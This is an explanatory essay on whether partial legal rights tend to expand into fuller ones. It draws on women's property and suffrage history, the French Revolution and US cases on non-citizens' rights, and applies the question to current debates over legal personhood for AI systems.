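# Whether partial rights lead to fuller rights, from women's suffrage to protections for AI systems

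## Partial rights, consistency arguments and the idea of a ratchet

When the law grants a class of people or things some rights but withholds others, advocates often argue that consistency requires granting the rest. In nineteenth-century New Jersey, a wife's legal rights passed to her husband under the common-law rule of coverture, until an act of 1852 gave wives their first rights to their own property. *1852 Married Women's Property Act*, on the New Jersey Women's History site, describes the act as "very limited in its scope". In 1857 Lucy Stone, a campaigner for women's rights, moved with her husband to a small farm she owned in Orange. She returned her tax bill unpaid, and the authorities sold some of her belongings. Her letter to the tax collector, reprinted on the same site in *Lucy Stone's Protest of Taxation Without Representation*, complained that women "suffer taxation and yet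 have no representation". By this reasoning, if she could own a farm and be taxed to support the government, she should also be able to vote for it.

### The form of the argument

A consistency argument says that if a legislature or court granted right A for reason R, R also covers right B, and there is no relevant difference between the two, then the same body is obliged to grant B too. Lawyers know this pattern from precedent. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) describes the worry that one decision will "set a precedent" for another as the claim that the justification for the first would also justify the second.

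Stone appealed to the reason Americans gave for men's representation, that a government may not tax people who have no voice in it, rather than to whatever reason the legislature had for the property act. The act mattered to her case because it let wives hold taxable property, which brought them under a principle that Stone's opponents already professed. A partial right can therefore support a later claim through the reason given for granting it, or through the new facts it creates about the people who hold it.

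In either case, the rationale determines how far the argument can go. Tutt (2010) points out in *"No Taxation Without Representation" in the American Woman Suffrage Movement* that the tax argument logically supported votes only for taxpayers.

In practice, people mostly dispute the premise that no relevant difference exists. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) describes a model of how people reason about this premise, developed by the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, and illustrates it with two cases from Peter Singer. Most people think it wrong to let a child drown in a nearby pond to save a new suit, but many of them think it acceptable to buy luxuries with money that could feed a starving child abroad. Someone who notices the mismatch looks for a difference between the cases, such as distance, and asks whether it matters morally by itself. If she thinks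 it doesn't, she can revise whichever judgment she finds less tenable, or propose another difference and begin again. She might say that many other people could feed the distant child. Singer replied by imagining other people around the pond, all doing nothing, and asking whether their inaction would excuse her from helping.

She could also revise in the less generous direction, by deciding that she was too demanding about the pond. The legal equivalent is levelling down, in which a legislature restores consistency by taking a right away from those who have it. New Jersey could have met Stone's complaint without giving women the vote, by ceasing to tax them or by handing their property back to their husbands. A consistency argument shows at most that two positions conflict, and which one people give up depends on how firmly they hold each.

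A principled line between A and B may still fail to hold, because, as Volokh stresses, that depends on whether other citizens, judges and legislators will draw it there. People can also live for a long time with a distinction that has no principled defence.

### Legal personhood in parts

All of this presupposes that a legislature can grant A without B. On what the legal philosopher Visa Kurki calls the Orthodox View, legal personhood looks like a single status: a being that holds rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them, is a person, and everything else is a thing. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, defends a rival account, the Bundle Theory. It treats personhood as a cluster of separable "incidents", much as lawyers treat ownership as a cluster of separate powers over a thing. Among the incidents are:

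- protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity;
- the capacity to own property, and immunity from being property;
- standing to sue, and the status of victim in criminal law;
- the power to make contracts without a representative;
- legal responsibility for one's own acts.

An infant has the protections of legal personhood, can own a house and can sue through a guardian, but cannot sign a contract alone or be held responsible for a crime. An adult of sound mind normally has all the elements of legal personhood. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War were non-persons for most legal purposes, yet the criminal law held them responsible as persons. Kurki argues that the Orthodox View's simple division into persons and things has trouble describing such mixed cases, as well as women's gradual progress towards full legal personhood. Kurki admits that the Bundle Theory leaves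 no sharp boundary between persons and non-persons.

Even a single legal incident can be granted in parts. In *Naylor v. Field* (1861), a New Jersey court had to consider whether the 1852 act that let a wife receive land and hold it as if she were single had also removed the statutory bar on her leaving land by will.

Sorting rights into three groups helps in judging whether they spread. Private-law rights are rights to own property, make contracts and sue for injury. Political rights are rights to vote, hold office and take part in public decisions. Welfare protections, such as laws against animal cruelty, shield a being from harm without giving it any power to act. In most Western legal systems, animals can neither own anything nor go to court. An entity can have rights in one group but not another. A business corporation, for example, has extensive private-law rights but cannot vote. Kurki's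 list of incidents does not include voting, so a being could hold every item on it and still have no political rights. Evidence that rights spread easily within one group, such as from owning a field to suing over damage to it, is therefore weak evidence that they spread to another group.

### What a ratchet would have to do

A ratchet turns one way and does not slip back. If rights work like a ratchet, each grant makes the next more likely, and legislatures and courts seldom reverse a grant. These two claims need separate tests because either could be true without the other. A group might keep a few rights for centuries and never gain another, or it might gain rights quickly and lose them all when the government changes.

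The claim about the next grant is a claim about probability. Volokh defines a slippery slope in just this way, as a case where decision A ends up "materially increasing the probability" that others will bring about B. He writes for people who dislike B, but the definition serves equally well for those who hope for it. The size of the increase may be called escalation:

**Escalation = P(B given A) − P(B given not A)**

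P(B given A) is the chance that the further right is granted if the legislature grants the earlier one, and P(B given not A) is the chance that it is granted anyway. The first minus the second is positive if the earlier right makes the further one more likely, and zero if it makes no difference. It can also be negative, if the half-measure satisfies enough people to reduce the pressure for further change.

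This effect is hard to measure because comparing places that granted A with places that did not can mislead badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the standard illustration. Storms follow falling mercury in a barometer more often than steady mercury, but the barometer does not cause the storms. A drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, a strong reform movement might win A early in places where it would have won B anyway.

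Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 states have a strong reform movement and 100 have a weak one.

| | States that granted A | B followed | States that refused A | B came anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong movement | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Weak movement | 20 | 3 (15%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All states | 100 | 63 (63%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |

Granting A raises the share of states that grant B by 5 percentage points, both where movements are strong and where they are weak. In the bottom row, B follows A in 63% of states and arrives without it in 22%, a gap of 41 points that a historian who looked only at that row might credit to A. The other 36 points arise because states with strong movements tend to grant both rights. The formula measures escalation only if everything else that affects B is the same in states with A and states without it.

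If the gain inside each row had been zero, the movement's strength would, in philosophers' terms, "screen off" A from B, meaning that once we knew the strength, knowing whether A was granted wouldn't help us predict B. But controlling for strength can also hide a real effect. Suppose that winning A brings a movement members and money, which it then uses to win B. If we compare states whose movements were equally strong *after* A was granted, we miss this effect, because A worked by making the movement stronger. We need to compare states whose movements were equally strong before the grant, but for most historical cases nobody measured that strength.

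By contrast, Volokh invents a case in which a full policy wins only because a partial one passed first. Voters choose between no school vouchers, vouchers for secular private schools only, and vouchers for all private schools. Against no vouchers, the full scheme gets 50%, short of a majority, while the secular scheme gets 60%. Once the secular scheme is in force, the full scheme beats it with 60%, because a fifth of the voters would have preferred no vouchers but dislike unequal treatment of religious schools even more. Most voters never accept that the two kinds of school must be treated equally, but a minority that cares about consistency is enough to pass the full scheme if it holds the swing votes.

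It is uncertain whether real people behave like that fifth of the voters. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examined the evidence that moral reasoning, particularly consistency reasoning, causes moral progress, and concluded that "we have no idea" whether it does. They note that inferring a cause from historical records requires showing that it occurs together with the effect, that it came first, and that nothing else caused both. They found that the historical case studies they examined did not meet these conditions. The laboratory evidence is also weak. In one experiment they discuss, people who first judged a case of pushing someone to his death to save five others then rated a milder version about half a point differently on a seven-point scale. That shift is small compared with a change like the abolition of slavery, and it may have nothing to do with consistency.

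But they argue against the idea that reasoning changes large numbers of minds directly. They leave open the possibility that it persuades a few people, whose views then spread through legal pressure or conformity. This matters for rights because a few judges can extend a right to a whole population, and judges, as Volokh observes, have to give principled reasons for the distinctions they draw.

A right's durability is similarly hard to interpret. The right may last because repealing it is hard, or because the coalition that won it has stayed in power. The grant itself has locked the right in only in the first case, but the two cases are hard to tell apart until the coalition loses power.

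### Three views, and why AI has revived the question

One view is that each right provides the argument for the next, so that the first starts a process that the people who granted it may not have intended. If so, escalation, as defined above, should be positive and reversals few. A second view is that partial rights can stay partial for as long as most people accept some difference between the class and full members of society. Escalation should then be near zero, also with few reversals. A third view is that rights depend on power. A class gets what it and its allies can extract, the arguments come afterwards, and whoever granted a right can take it back. In that case, an earlier right should do little to make further rights more likely once the balance of power is held constant, except where it shifts that balance, and reversals should come when the balance turns against the class.

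History can help decide between them by showing whether the earlier right caused the later one or both came from the same movement, whether a half-measure sped up the full measure or replaced it, and whether the gains lasted. The pattern may also depend on having human claimants. Stone could write to the newspapers, refuse to pay and accept the loss of her goods, but a river or a ship with legal standing depends on people to press its case.

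AI systems have made these questions practical. Brakel (2026) wrote *Should AIs be people too?* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes AI personhood. The essay reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in June 2026, and that legislators in several US states have moved to prohibit AI personhood. In a US poll in June 2026, 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The United Foundation for AI Rights, an advocacy group, has compared bans on AI personhood to the laws that denied women the vote. Brakel rejects the comparison and distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which includes political rights.

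That distinction is useful to lawmakers only if the thin kind can stay thin. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, are confident that societies can split up the bundle and give an AI system only the parts that solve a particular problem, "sanctionability without suffrage" for instance. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has done, and nobody infers that ships have interests. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls such hybrid arrangements "another route to incoherence". Unlike a ship, an AI system may also bring claims itself. Brakel expects that systems with free-speech rights would go to court, even against a modest rule such as a requirement to label their output.

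## The view that each right supplies the argument for the next

The best-known statement of this view comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the early 1830s. He wrote in *Democracy in America* that once a nation starts to change the qualification for voting, it will sooner or later abolish it: "concession follows concession, and no stop can be made short of universal suffrage". He thought no rule in the history of society was more invariable.

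Tocqueville gave two reasons why each extension of the vote leads to another. Each one adds voters to the democratic side, which can then demand more. And people who still can't vote resent their exclusion more as the number who can vote grows. His example was Maryland, which men of rank had founded and which he said was the first state to proclaim universal suffrage. Its upper class had lost control and voted for democratic laws to win the goodwill of the people who now had power.

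Neither reason is a consistency argument. On Tocqueville's account, a landowner who still thinks labourers are unfit to vote can give them the vote because he needs the support of their friends.

John Adams, later the second US president, had made much the same forecast in 1776, as a warning. In *Inventing Human Rights*, Hunt (2007) quotes his letter advising against any change to the voting qualifications in Massachusetts. "There will be no End of it", Adams wrote, because women, boys from 12 to 21 and men without a farthing would all make claims. Hunt explains that Adams did not really expect women or boys to ask, and mentioned them to make the claim of men without property look absurd.

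The "universal" suffrage that Tocqueville admired left out women, and no country let women vote in national elections until the end of the nineteenth century. Hunt notes that the legal position of free Black Americans got worse in many states after 1776. Tocqueville's mechanism may explain why the process stopped there. Each extension strengthened the people who had just received the vote, and white men without property had no particular reason to use their new strength for anyone else.

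### Marshall's three centuries

In *Citizenship and Social Class* (1950), the sociologist T. H. Marshall described a longer sequence in England. He divided citizenship into three kinds of rights and assigned the formation of each to a different century: civil rights (personal liberty, free speech, property, contract and access to the courts) to the eighteenth, political rights to the nineteenth, and social rights (from a minimum of economic security to a full share in society's way of life) to the twentieth.

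Marshall's history contains some real links between the stages. After the Reform Act of 1832 fewer than a fifth of adult men could vote, but any man was free to earn, save, and buy or rent the property that would qualify him. Marshall therefore calls the nineteenth-century vote a secondary product of civil rights. Parliament did not give men the vote simply as persons until 1918. The vote in turn helped to produce public elementary education, because a democracy needed educated voters, and Marshall regards that schooling as the first decisive step towards the social rights of the twentieth century.

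But the same history includes a large step backwards. In the 1790s, the Speenhamland system of poor relief offered, in effect, a guaranteed minimum wage and family allowances. The Poor Law of 1834 abandoned that system. Relief became an alternative to citizenship, because people who asked for it gave up their liberty by entering the workhouse and lost any vote they had. The loss of the vote remained a penalty until 1918.

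The early Factory Acts, which limited working hours, show how a protection can count against further rights. Parliament applied them to women and children but not to grown men, on the ground that a citizen should be free to make his own contracts. As Marshall puts it, women were protected because they were not citizens, and campaigners for women's rights saw the insult. If people are given a protection because they supposedly cannot look after themselves, opponents can use the same reason to refuse them the vote.

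### The French declaration of 1789

In Hunt's account of the French Revolution, argument did far more to extend rights. In August 1789 the National Assembly adopted the Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen, which stated that men are born free and equal in rights but did not specify who counted. That December a deputy, Pierre Brunet de Latuque, complained that officials were leaving Protestants off the voting lists because the election rules did not mention them. He argued that the declaration made no exceptions, so anyone who met the age and tax conditions could vote. Two days later the Count of Clermont-Tonnerre extended the reasoning to Jews, and to executioners and actors, whose occupations the law treated as dishonourable. On 24 December the Assembly gave equal political rights to Protestants and to all professions, but postponed a decision on Jews.

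The Abbé Maury, a conservative deputy, had tried to distinguish Protestants from Jews. Protestants, he said, shared the religion and laws of Catholics and already exercised the same rights in practice. The Spanish and Portuguese Jews of southern France replied that they also already took part in local politics. In January 1790 the Assembly accepted their claim by 374 votes to 224. Deputies from Alsace and Lorraine, where most French Jews lived, protested that the exception would soon be extended to all other Jews, and the Assembly extended it on 27 September 1791. Of the thousands of grievance lists that French communities had drawn up in the spring of 1789, only eight had asked for equal rights for Jews.

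This episode fits a consistency argument unusually well. Maury proposed a relevant difference, the southern Jews showed that part of it applied to them as much as to Protestants, and their opponents could see what would follow. But to gain equality, Jews had to swear an oath giving up the privileges that the monarchy had granted their communities, including their own courts.

In the colonies, argument alone achieved much less. In March 1790 the Assembly excluded them from the constitution, and so from the declaration, because it said their climate, customs and products were different. In May 1791 it gave political rights to free men of colour whose parents had both been free. It withdrew those rights in September, then restored them to a wider group the following April. By then enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had risen in revolt, and many deputies hoped the free men of colour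 would help contain them. The deputies abolished slavery in February 1794, when France was at war with Britain and Spain and in danger of losing the colony. Hunt concedes that they had little choice, but she points out that Britain and Spain, fighting over the same island, could promise freedom to those who joined them without abolishing slavery for everyone. She thinks general abolition would have been inconceivable without the declaration.

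Women gained equal inheritance and the right to divorce during the French Revolution, but not the vote. In July 1790 the philosopher Condorcet published an argument for giving it to them. He wrote that people have rights because they can feel, form moral ideas and reason about them, and that women therefore have the same rights as men. Very few deputies agreed with him, and in October 1793 the deputies banned women's political clubs. Hunt explains the order in which the Assembly discussed each group's rights by a scale of "conceivability", with Protestants near the top and women near the bottom. Once the Assembly had discussed one group, it became easier to imagine the next one down as citizens. She sees support for this logic in the fact that women's rights were discussed at all, but this is weak evidence that partial rights lead to fuller ones, because the argument for women's rights came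 last and was rejected.

In a review of the book, Leebaw (2008) objected that Hunt seems to treat the idea of rights as if it could act by itself. The historian Timothy Tackett, whom Hunt cites, offers another explanation for the change of opinion about Protestants. He traces it to moderate deputies who had grown tired of obstruction from the right and sided with the left. Britain followed the same order without any declaration of universal rights, admitting Catholics to Parliament in 1829 and Jews in 1858, though the gap was 29 years and France's was less than two. The order may reflect how strongly people disliked each group. The declaration may have shortened the gap in France, but so may the revolution that produced it.

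Hunt also reports a consequence that complicates her thesis. Before 1789, people could defend exclusion by appealing to custom. Afterwards, they needed a reason why some humans should not have the rights of all humans. Nineteenth-century writers responded to this inconsistency by arguing that biological differences, in race and in women's bodies, justified exclusion.

### The escalator of reason

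Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) suggests why invented differences of this kind might fail in the long run. It compares starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator, because once we are on it, how far we travel no longer depends on what we want. Singer argues that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and members of one's community. But someone who has to justify her conduct to the whole community must give reasons that others could accept, and these give her interests no more weight than theirs. Nothing limits this reasoning to the community, so a person who keeps reasoning this way will eventually give equal weight to the interests of everyone her decision affects, including animals.

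In *Outsiders*, Singer applies this argument to nationality. Thinkers in many times and places have found it obvious that we owe more to people of our own race or religion, but most contemporary ethicists do not. Singer argues that if strong intuitions were not enough to justify favouring one's own race, they are not enough to justify favouring one's fellow citizens either.

This reasoning can gain a group many rights without leading to full rights, because equal consideration of interests does not require identical rights. A pig, for example, has an interest in avoiding pain but not in voting. People can also fail to notice where their own arguments lead. In 1781, nine years before his essay on women, Condorcet published a pamphlet calling for the abolition of slavery and for reforms on behalf of peasants and Protestants, but it did not mention women. If such a determined reasoner could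 miss the implication for that long, the process may be too slow to predict what a legislature will do next.

### How one decision makes another likelier

Tocqueville's growing electorate and Singer's escalator could leave very similar historical records, so it helps to distinguish the ways one decision can make another more likely. Volokh does this, using the running example of a gun registration law that might lead to a law confiscating guns.

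**Equality and precedent.** Volokh imagines the US Supreme Court deciding whether the government may punish insults. Four justices would let it punish any insult. The other five would all rather protect every insult than none, but some of them would most like to let the government punish only racist, sexist and anti-religious insults, while others think singling those out is the worst option. A proposal to allow punishment of every insult loses by five votes to four. A proposal covering only bigoted insults passes, because the justices who want exactly that join the four. The justices who cannot accept the distinction then join the four to extend the rule to every insult, even though no justice has changed his or her mind.

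This is a pure consistency argument, and Volokh thinks it may have shaped American law. Courts protected political advocacy, then extended protection to entertainment in *Winters v. New York* (1948) and later to most sexual speech, partly because they could not find a workable line between ideas that deserved protection and ideas that did not. A judge can choose a narrow rationale for A, or write that A should not lead to B, but Volokh expects this to have limited effect on later judges who see no difference between A and B.

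Laws can change attitudes, because people often assume that whatever the law allows must be right. In 1979, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court let the police record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress debated similar tracking of email and web addresses. Most people on both sides took the telephone rule to be correct and argued about whether the internet was like the telephone. They were arguing from consistency, but they accepted the starting point only because it was already law. Likewise, a right that a legislature grants for convenience could come to look deserved, and people could then use it to argue for further rights.

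**Tolerance of small changes.** Gun registration may look too minor to be worth fighting over, and so may each later restriction, until together they come close to confiscation. This process doesn't depend on consistency, and it works best if nobody compares the latest step with the starting point. The Dutch legal scholar Kees Waaldijk described a "law of small change" in the recognition of same-sex couples.

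One step can also make the next cheaper. With a gun register, the police can search only the homes of registered owners instead of every home, so confiscation costs less and attracts voters who cared mainly about the expense. This isn't a consistency argument either. An example from the history of rights might be a tax office's list of women who own property, which officials could also use to enrol them as voters.

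One reform can lead to another by shifting political power. If gun registration is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and fewer voters will then oppose confiscation. Tocqueville's claim about the franchise has the same form, except that each reform adds supporters instead of removing opponents. A victory can also give a movement momentum by making legislators think it is winning. Neither effect requires anyone to see an inconsistency.

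Volokh finds only some of these routes plausible for guns, chiefly the lower cost of confiscation, and he accepts that A sometimes makes B less likely. Which routes matter should also depend on the kind of right. A vote directly increases its holder's political power, while property does so indirectly, since owners can pay for lawyers and campaigns. A law against cruelty gives those it protects no political power, so a class with only welfare protections depends on other people to notice the inconsistency and care about it.

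### Do people change their minds when they see an inconsistency?

In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar argue that people regularly revise their moral judgments to make them consistent. On their account, someone who notices that she has judged two similar cases differently feels the conflict as well as thinks about it, so consistency reasoning can change her gut reactions along with her stated opinions. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt takes nearly the opposite view. In a passage that Stanley (2019) quotes, he describes moral reasoning as usually "a post hoc construction", which people produce after they reach a judgment.

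Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested this with a conflict between two common beliefs. Most people agree with the principle that, when lives are at stake, one should do whatever will save the greatest number. Most also think that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. The researchers recruited 195 people online and asked them to judge a series of short stories. The last story was the transplant case for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Everyone then rated the principle from 0 to 100, among unrelated statements that disguised the study's purpose. About six hours later, 67 of them rated it again.

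People who had read the transplant case agreed less with the principle, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation at first and 0.6 after the delay. In a second experiment, with 117 people who completed both parts, some participants rated the principle only after the delay. Among them, a randomly chosen person who had not read the transplant case had a 67% chance of agreeing more with the principle than a randomly chosen person who had. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The change therefore does not seem to depend on being asked about the principle straight after the story.

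This is decent evidence that noticing an inconsistency can change a moral belief for at least a few hours. But participants judged that the killing was wrong and then weakened their belief in the general principle, which is the opposite of what would help rights spread. The researchers did not ask about the surgeon a second time, so they could not have detected a change in that judgment. Still, a man who believes in equal rights but thinks women should not vote could respond in the same way, by weakening his belief in equal rights. Horne and colleagues add that people with strong convictions, especially ones they have expressed in public, may deny that the principle applies to the case.

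He may never have meant the principle as strictly as it sounds. Philosophers disagree about whether to give up a principle or a judgment about a particular case when the two conflict. Lerner (2013) argues against giving principles priority, citing evidence that people readily endorse false generalisations such as "all ducks lay eggs", although male ducks lay none. Some of the deputies who voted for "men are born and remain free and equal in rights" may have meant it this loosely, and if so, pointing to an exception would not have troubled them much.

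Longer exposure to argument also has some effect. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023), Oktar, Lerner and colleagues followed 137 students on a moral philosophy course at Princeton University and 62 who were not taking it. At the start and end of the semester, the students rated issues such as eating meat, immigration restrictions and reparations for slavery on seven-point scales. The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more than the other students' did. Those who came to rely less on intuition changed their views most. Those who came to deliberate more became more confident in their views but did not change them more. The students had chosen their own courses, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The main result counts movement in any direction, so it does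 not show whether the course made anyone more generous.

### Settling the matter by taking rights away

The French reformers often offered their audience a choice between two consistent positions. Clermont-Tonnerre told the Assembly to forbid plays or stop treating actors as dishonourable. Condorcet wrote that either no human being has true rights or all have the same ones. Both assumed their audience would reject the first option.

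In 1792 Thomas Taylor, an English translator of Plato, used this kind of argument against women's rights. Mary Wollstonecraft had just published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. Taylor replied anonymously with *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which argued with mock seriousness that the same reasoning gave rights to animals. Taylor meant readers to find that absurd and conclude that the case for women was flawed.

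Taylor's argument is logically as good as Wollstonecraft's. If women's rights imply animals' rights, a reader can accept both, reject both, or deny the implication, for example because women, unlike horses, can reason about laws. The joke works less well now because readers became certain of women's rights, and Singer seriously defends a moral circle that includes animals. But the parody shows how a long chain of implications can hurt the people near its beginning if their opponents persuade the public that the end of the chain is ridiculous.

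Courts sometimes level down too, as the US Supreme Court did in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017). Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962 to an unmarried American father and Dominican mother. Under the law at the time, an unmarried American mother could pass her citizenship to a child born abroad if she had once lived in the United States for a year. An unmarried American father needed ten years of residence, five of them after he turned 14, and Morales-Santana's father had left 20 days too early. The Court agreed that the difference was unconstitutional sex discrimination, but its remedy was to apply the longer requirement, by then five years, to mothers as well, so Morales-Santana did not become a citizen.

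The Court said that judges should ordinarily extend a benefit to the people left out. It did not do so in this case because the one-year rule was an exception, and it thought Congress would rather give up the exception than the general rule.

A legislature is less likely to level down soon after granting a partial right. The easiest way to level down is to repeal the right, and the majority that granted it will block repeal for as long as that majority lasts. In Volokh's school voucher example, if nobody's preferences change, the 60% who chose secular vouchers over none will also vote against repeal. Voters who dislike the unequal treatment of religious schools can then end it only by voting to include those schools.

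A court can remove that obstacle by forbidding the halfway position. Voters then have to choose between no vouchers and vouchers for all, and in Volokh's example they split 50–50. The result could be levelling down, where everyone is denied the benefit, as happened when some Southern officials closed public schools to avoid integrating them.

Defenders of the ratchet reply that a right becomes harder to withdraw once people rely on it. People marry, buy land or have children on the assumption that the right will last, and they will usually fight harder to keep it than they fought to get it. *Morales-Santana* is consistent with this. The justices applied the stricter rule only to future births, so nobody who had inherited citizenship from an unmarried mother lost it.

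France's attempt to restore slavery shows that taking back a right can bring heavy losses, and that those losses vary widely. In 1802 Napoleon sent an expedition to Saint-Domingue, where people had been free for about eight years. Of the 60,000 soldiers who went, by Hunt's account, only a few thousand came back, and the colony became independent Haiti. But in Guadeloupe the French killed or deported a tenth of the population and restored slavery, which lasted in the remaining French colonies until 1848. People there had relied on their freedom too, but reliance protected it only where they could inflict greater losses than Napoleon would accept. The restored monarchy lost far less by taking back the right to divorce, which the revolution had granted in 1792. It abolished divorce in 1816, and French couples did not regain the right until 1884, on narrower terms.

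## The view that partial rights can stay partial

A permanent resident of the United States can own a house, sign contracts and sue, but cannot vote for Congress or the president. Most democracies treat foreign residents similarly. This is the clearest example of a stable partial status, a lasting legal position with some rights but not others. It also resembles the contract, property and injury claims that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

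The American case is a good test of whether partial rights lead to fuller ones, because non-citizens there tried to build on the rights they had won. In the 1970s they won equal treatment in welfare and work, then argued unsuccessfully that the same reasoning entitled them to vote.

### Equal treatment in welfare and work

The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, forbids states to deny any "person" the equal protection of their laws. In 1886 the US Supreme Court decided that "person" includes non-citizens. But Tirres (2023) recounts in *The Unfinished Revolution for Immigrant Civil Rights* that the Court largely went on letting states keep land, jobs and public money for citizens, on the theory that a state has a "special public interest" in saving its resources for its own people. In 1968 the Department of Labor counted 81 occupations in which at least one state restricted non-citizens.

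Carmen Richardson moved from Mexico to Arizona in 1956. By 1969 she was 64 and totally disabled, but Arizona refused her disability assistance because she was not a citizen and had not yet lived in the country for 15 years. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for her without dissent. It called non-citizens a "discrete and insular" minority, a term for groups that cannot count on ordinary politics to protect them. A state that treated them worse than citizens would now face strict scrutiny, which requires it to show that the law is closely tailored to a very important purpose. Under the usual test, rational basis, a state needs only a plausible link between the law and a legitimate purpose, and it nearly always wins.

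The Court's reasoning could apply well beyond welfare. It said that non-citizens pay taxes and may have to serve in the army, so a state cannot treat its revenue as belonging to citizens alone. Lucy Stone had used the same premise about taxes to claim the vote, and the justices could see that the reasoning might extend to voting. Tirres reports that Justice Byron White asked one of the lawyers at the hearing whether he couldn't make "exactly the same argument" about voting. The lawyer would not rule it out, and White said he expected to see him back the next year with a voting case.

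State officials and the Supreme Court quickly extended the ruling within economic life. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania and California said their states could no longer bar non-citizens from jobs such as vet, estate agent, pharmacist and insurance broker, although *Graham* had concerned none of these. In *Sugarman v. Dougall* (1973), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down New York's rule that only citizens could hold permanent posts in its competitive civil service. The rule excluded non-citizens from working as typists and sanitation workers, even though the civil service law did not require citizenship for many senior posts. On the same day, the Court opened the legal profession to non-citizens in the case of Fré Le Poole Griffiths, a Dutch lawyer.

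The hearings in these two cases had gone less smoothly than the results suggest. Chief Justice Warren Burger asked for a "theory of the difference" between citizens and non-citizens. Thurgood Marshall, one of the Court's liberals, asked the civil servants' lawyer to name any right that he would not claim for non-citizens. When the lawyer couldn't, Marshall asked what the benefit of American citizenship was. Justice Harry Blackmun set a limit in his *Sugarman* opinion that the lawyers had not. Because a state may define its own "political community", it could still reserve for citizens the vote, elected office and posts whose holders "participate directly in the formulation, execution, or review of broad public policy".

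### The claim to vote

Three men soon challenged that limit in court. Daiil Park, a refugee from North Korea, had won the right to practise law in Alaska and sued for the right to vote there. Lester Perkins had successfully challenged his exclusion from veterinary medicine in Maryland and wanted to serve on juries. Peter Skafte, a Dutch citizen in Colorado with a child at a public school, wanted to vote in school board elections. All three lost, and the courts in all three cases relied on Blackmun's passage about the political community, though he had not needed it to decide the civil service case. The Supreme Court affirmed the jury ruling in 1976 without giving reasons and dismissed Skafte's appeal in 1977.

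Blackmun's assurance that the ruling would not extend to voting had a large effect, despite Volokh's doubts about such assurances. This was most likely because later judges saw a difference between holding a job and voting. The Colorado court hardly argued the point, and its statement that non-citizens "are not a part of the political community" would not persuade anyone who doubted it.

Because of the suits, non-citizens may even have lost some of what they had already won. In *Foley v. Connelie* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld, by six to three, a 1927 New York law that only citizens could be state troopers. A year later, in *Ambach v. Norwick*, it upheld a similar rule for New York's public school teachers by five to four. Both times it applied the lenient rational-basis test. Tirres argues that the voting suits had made conservative fears about *Graham* look justified, and points out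 that Burger asked at the *Foley* hearing whether a win for Foley would let non-citizens serve on juries and vote. But the Court had also become more conservative since 1971, and 24 other states had citizenship rules specifically for state police, so the Court might have upheld New York's rule anyway.

Justice Potter Stewart conceded that the *Foley* judgment was "difficult if not impossible to reconcile" with the full reasoning of some earlier, more generous decisions. He voted for it because he had come to doubt those decisions, some of which he had joined.

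### The difference the Court relied on

The Court distinguished between living in a society and governing it. Burger wrote in *Foley* that the law gave non-citizens schooling, welfare and the chance to earn a living, but that "the right to govern is reserved to citizens". He reasoned that troopers share in governing because they decide whom to stop, search and arrest. In *Ambach*, Justice Lewis Powell called the distinction between citizens and non-citizens "ordinarily irrelevant to private activity" but fundamental to the government of a state. He held that teaching counts as a function of government because teachers prepare children for citizenship.

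The dissenters thought the Court was wrong to let states reserve these jobs for citizens. In *Foley*, Justice John Paul Stevens asked what made non-citizens unfit to be troopers. He argued that if the concern was disloyalty, it should disqualify them as lawyers too, but the Court had let them practise law. He also argued that taking no part in democratic decisions had nothing to do with police work. Marshall added that New York let anyone, citizen or not, arrest a person who committed an offence in their presence.

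*Ambach* also involved a consistency argument based on a small political right. Susan Norwick, a Scottish teacher with two American degrees, pointed out that New York City let non-citizen parents vote for local school boards and sit on them. If foreigners could help run the schools, she argued, the state had no rational ground for refusing to let them teach. The Court replied in a footnote that board members teach no classes and that pupils rarely know who they are. Powell admitted in private notes, which Tirres found, that he thought the New York law "silly" but was not sure it was beyond the state's power.

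The line sorts jobs poorly. Yet no justice in *Foley* or *Ambach* proposed moving it far enough to let non-citizens vote, and Stevens wrote in his dissent that no non-citizen had a constitutional right to vote. Both sides agreed that governing belongs to citizens, though they disagreed about which jobs count as governing. A partial status can evidently last despite much confusion about its exact limits if people agree on the basic principle.

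Permanent resident status has changed less than the particular rights that come with it. In 1996 Congress authorised the states to deny permanent residents a range of public benefits, which the states could not do on their own under *Graham*.

### Two ways to stop an extension

One way a court can try to keep a partial right partial is to state the relevant difference in the decision that grants the right, as Blackmun did in *Sugarman*. Later courts can then cite that difference when someone asks for more. But anyone can examine the stated difference and show that it doesn't fit, as Stevens did with the troopers.

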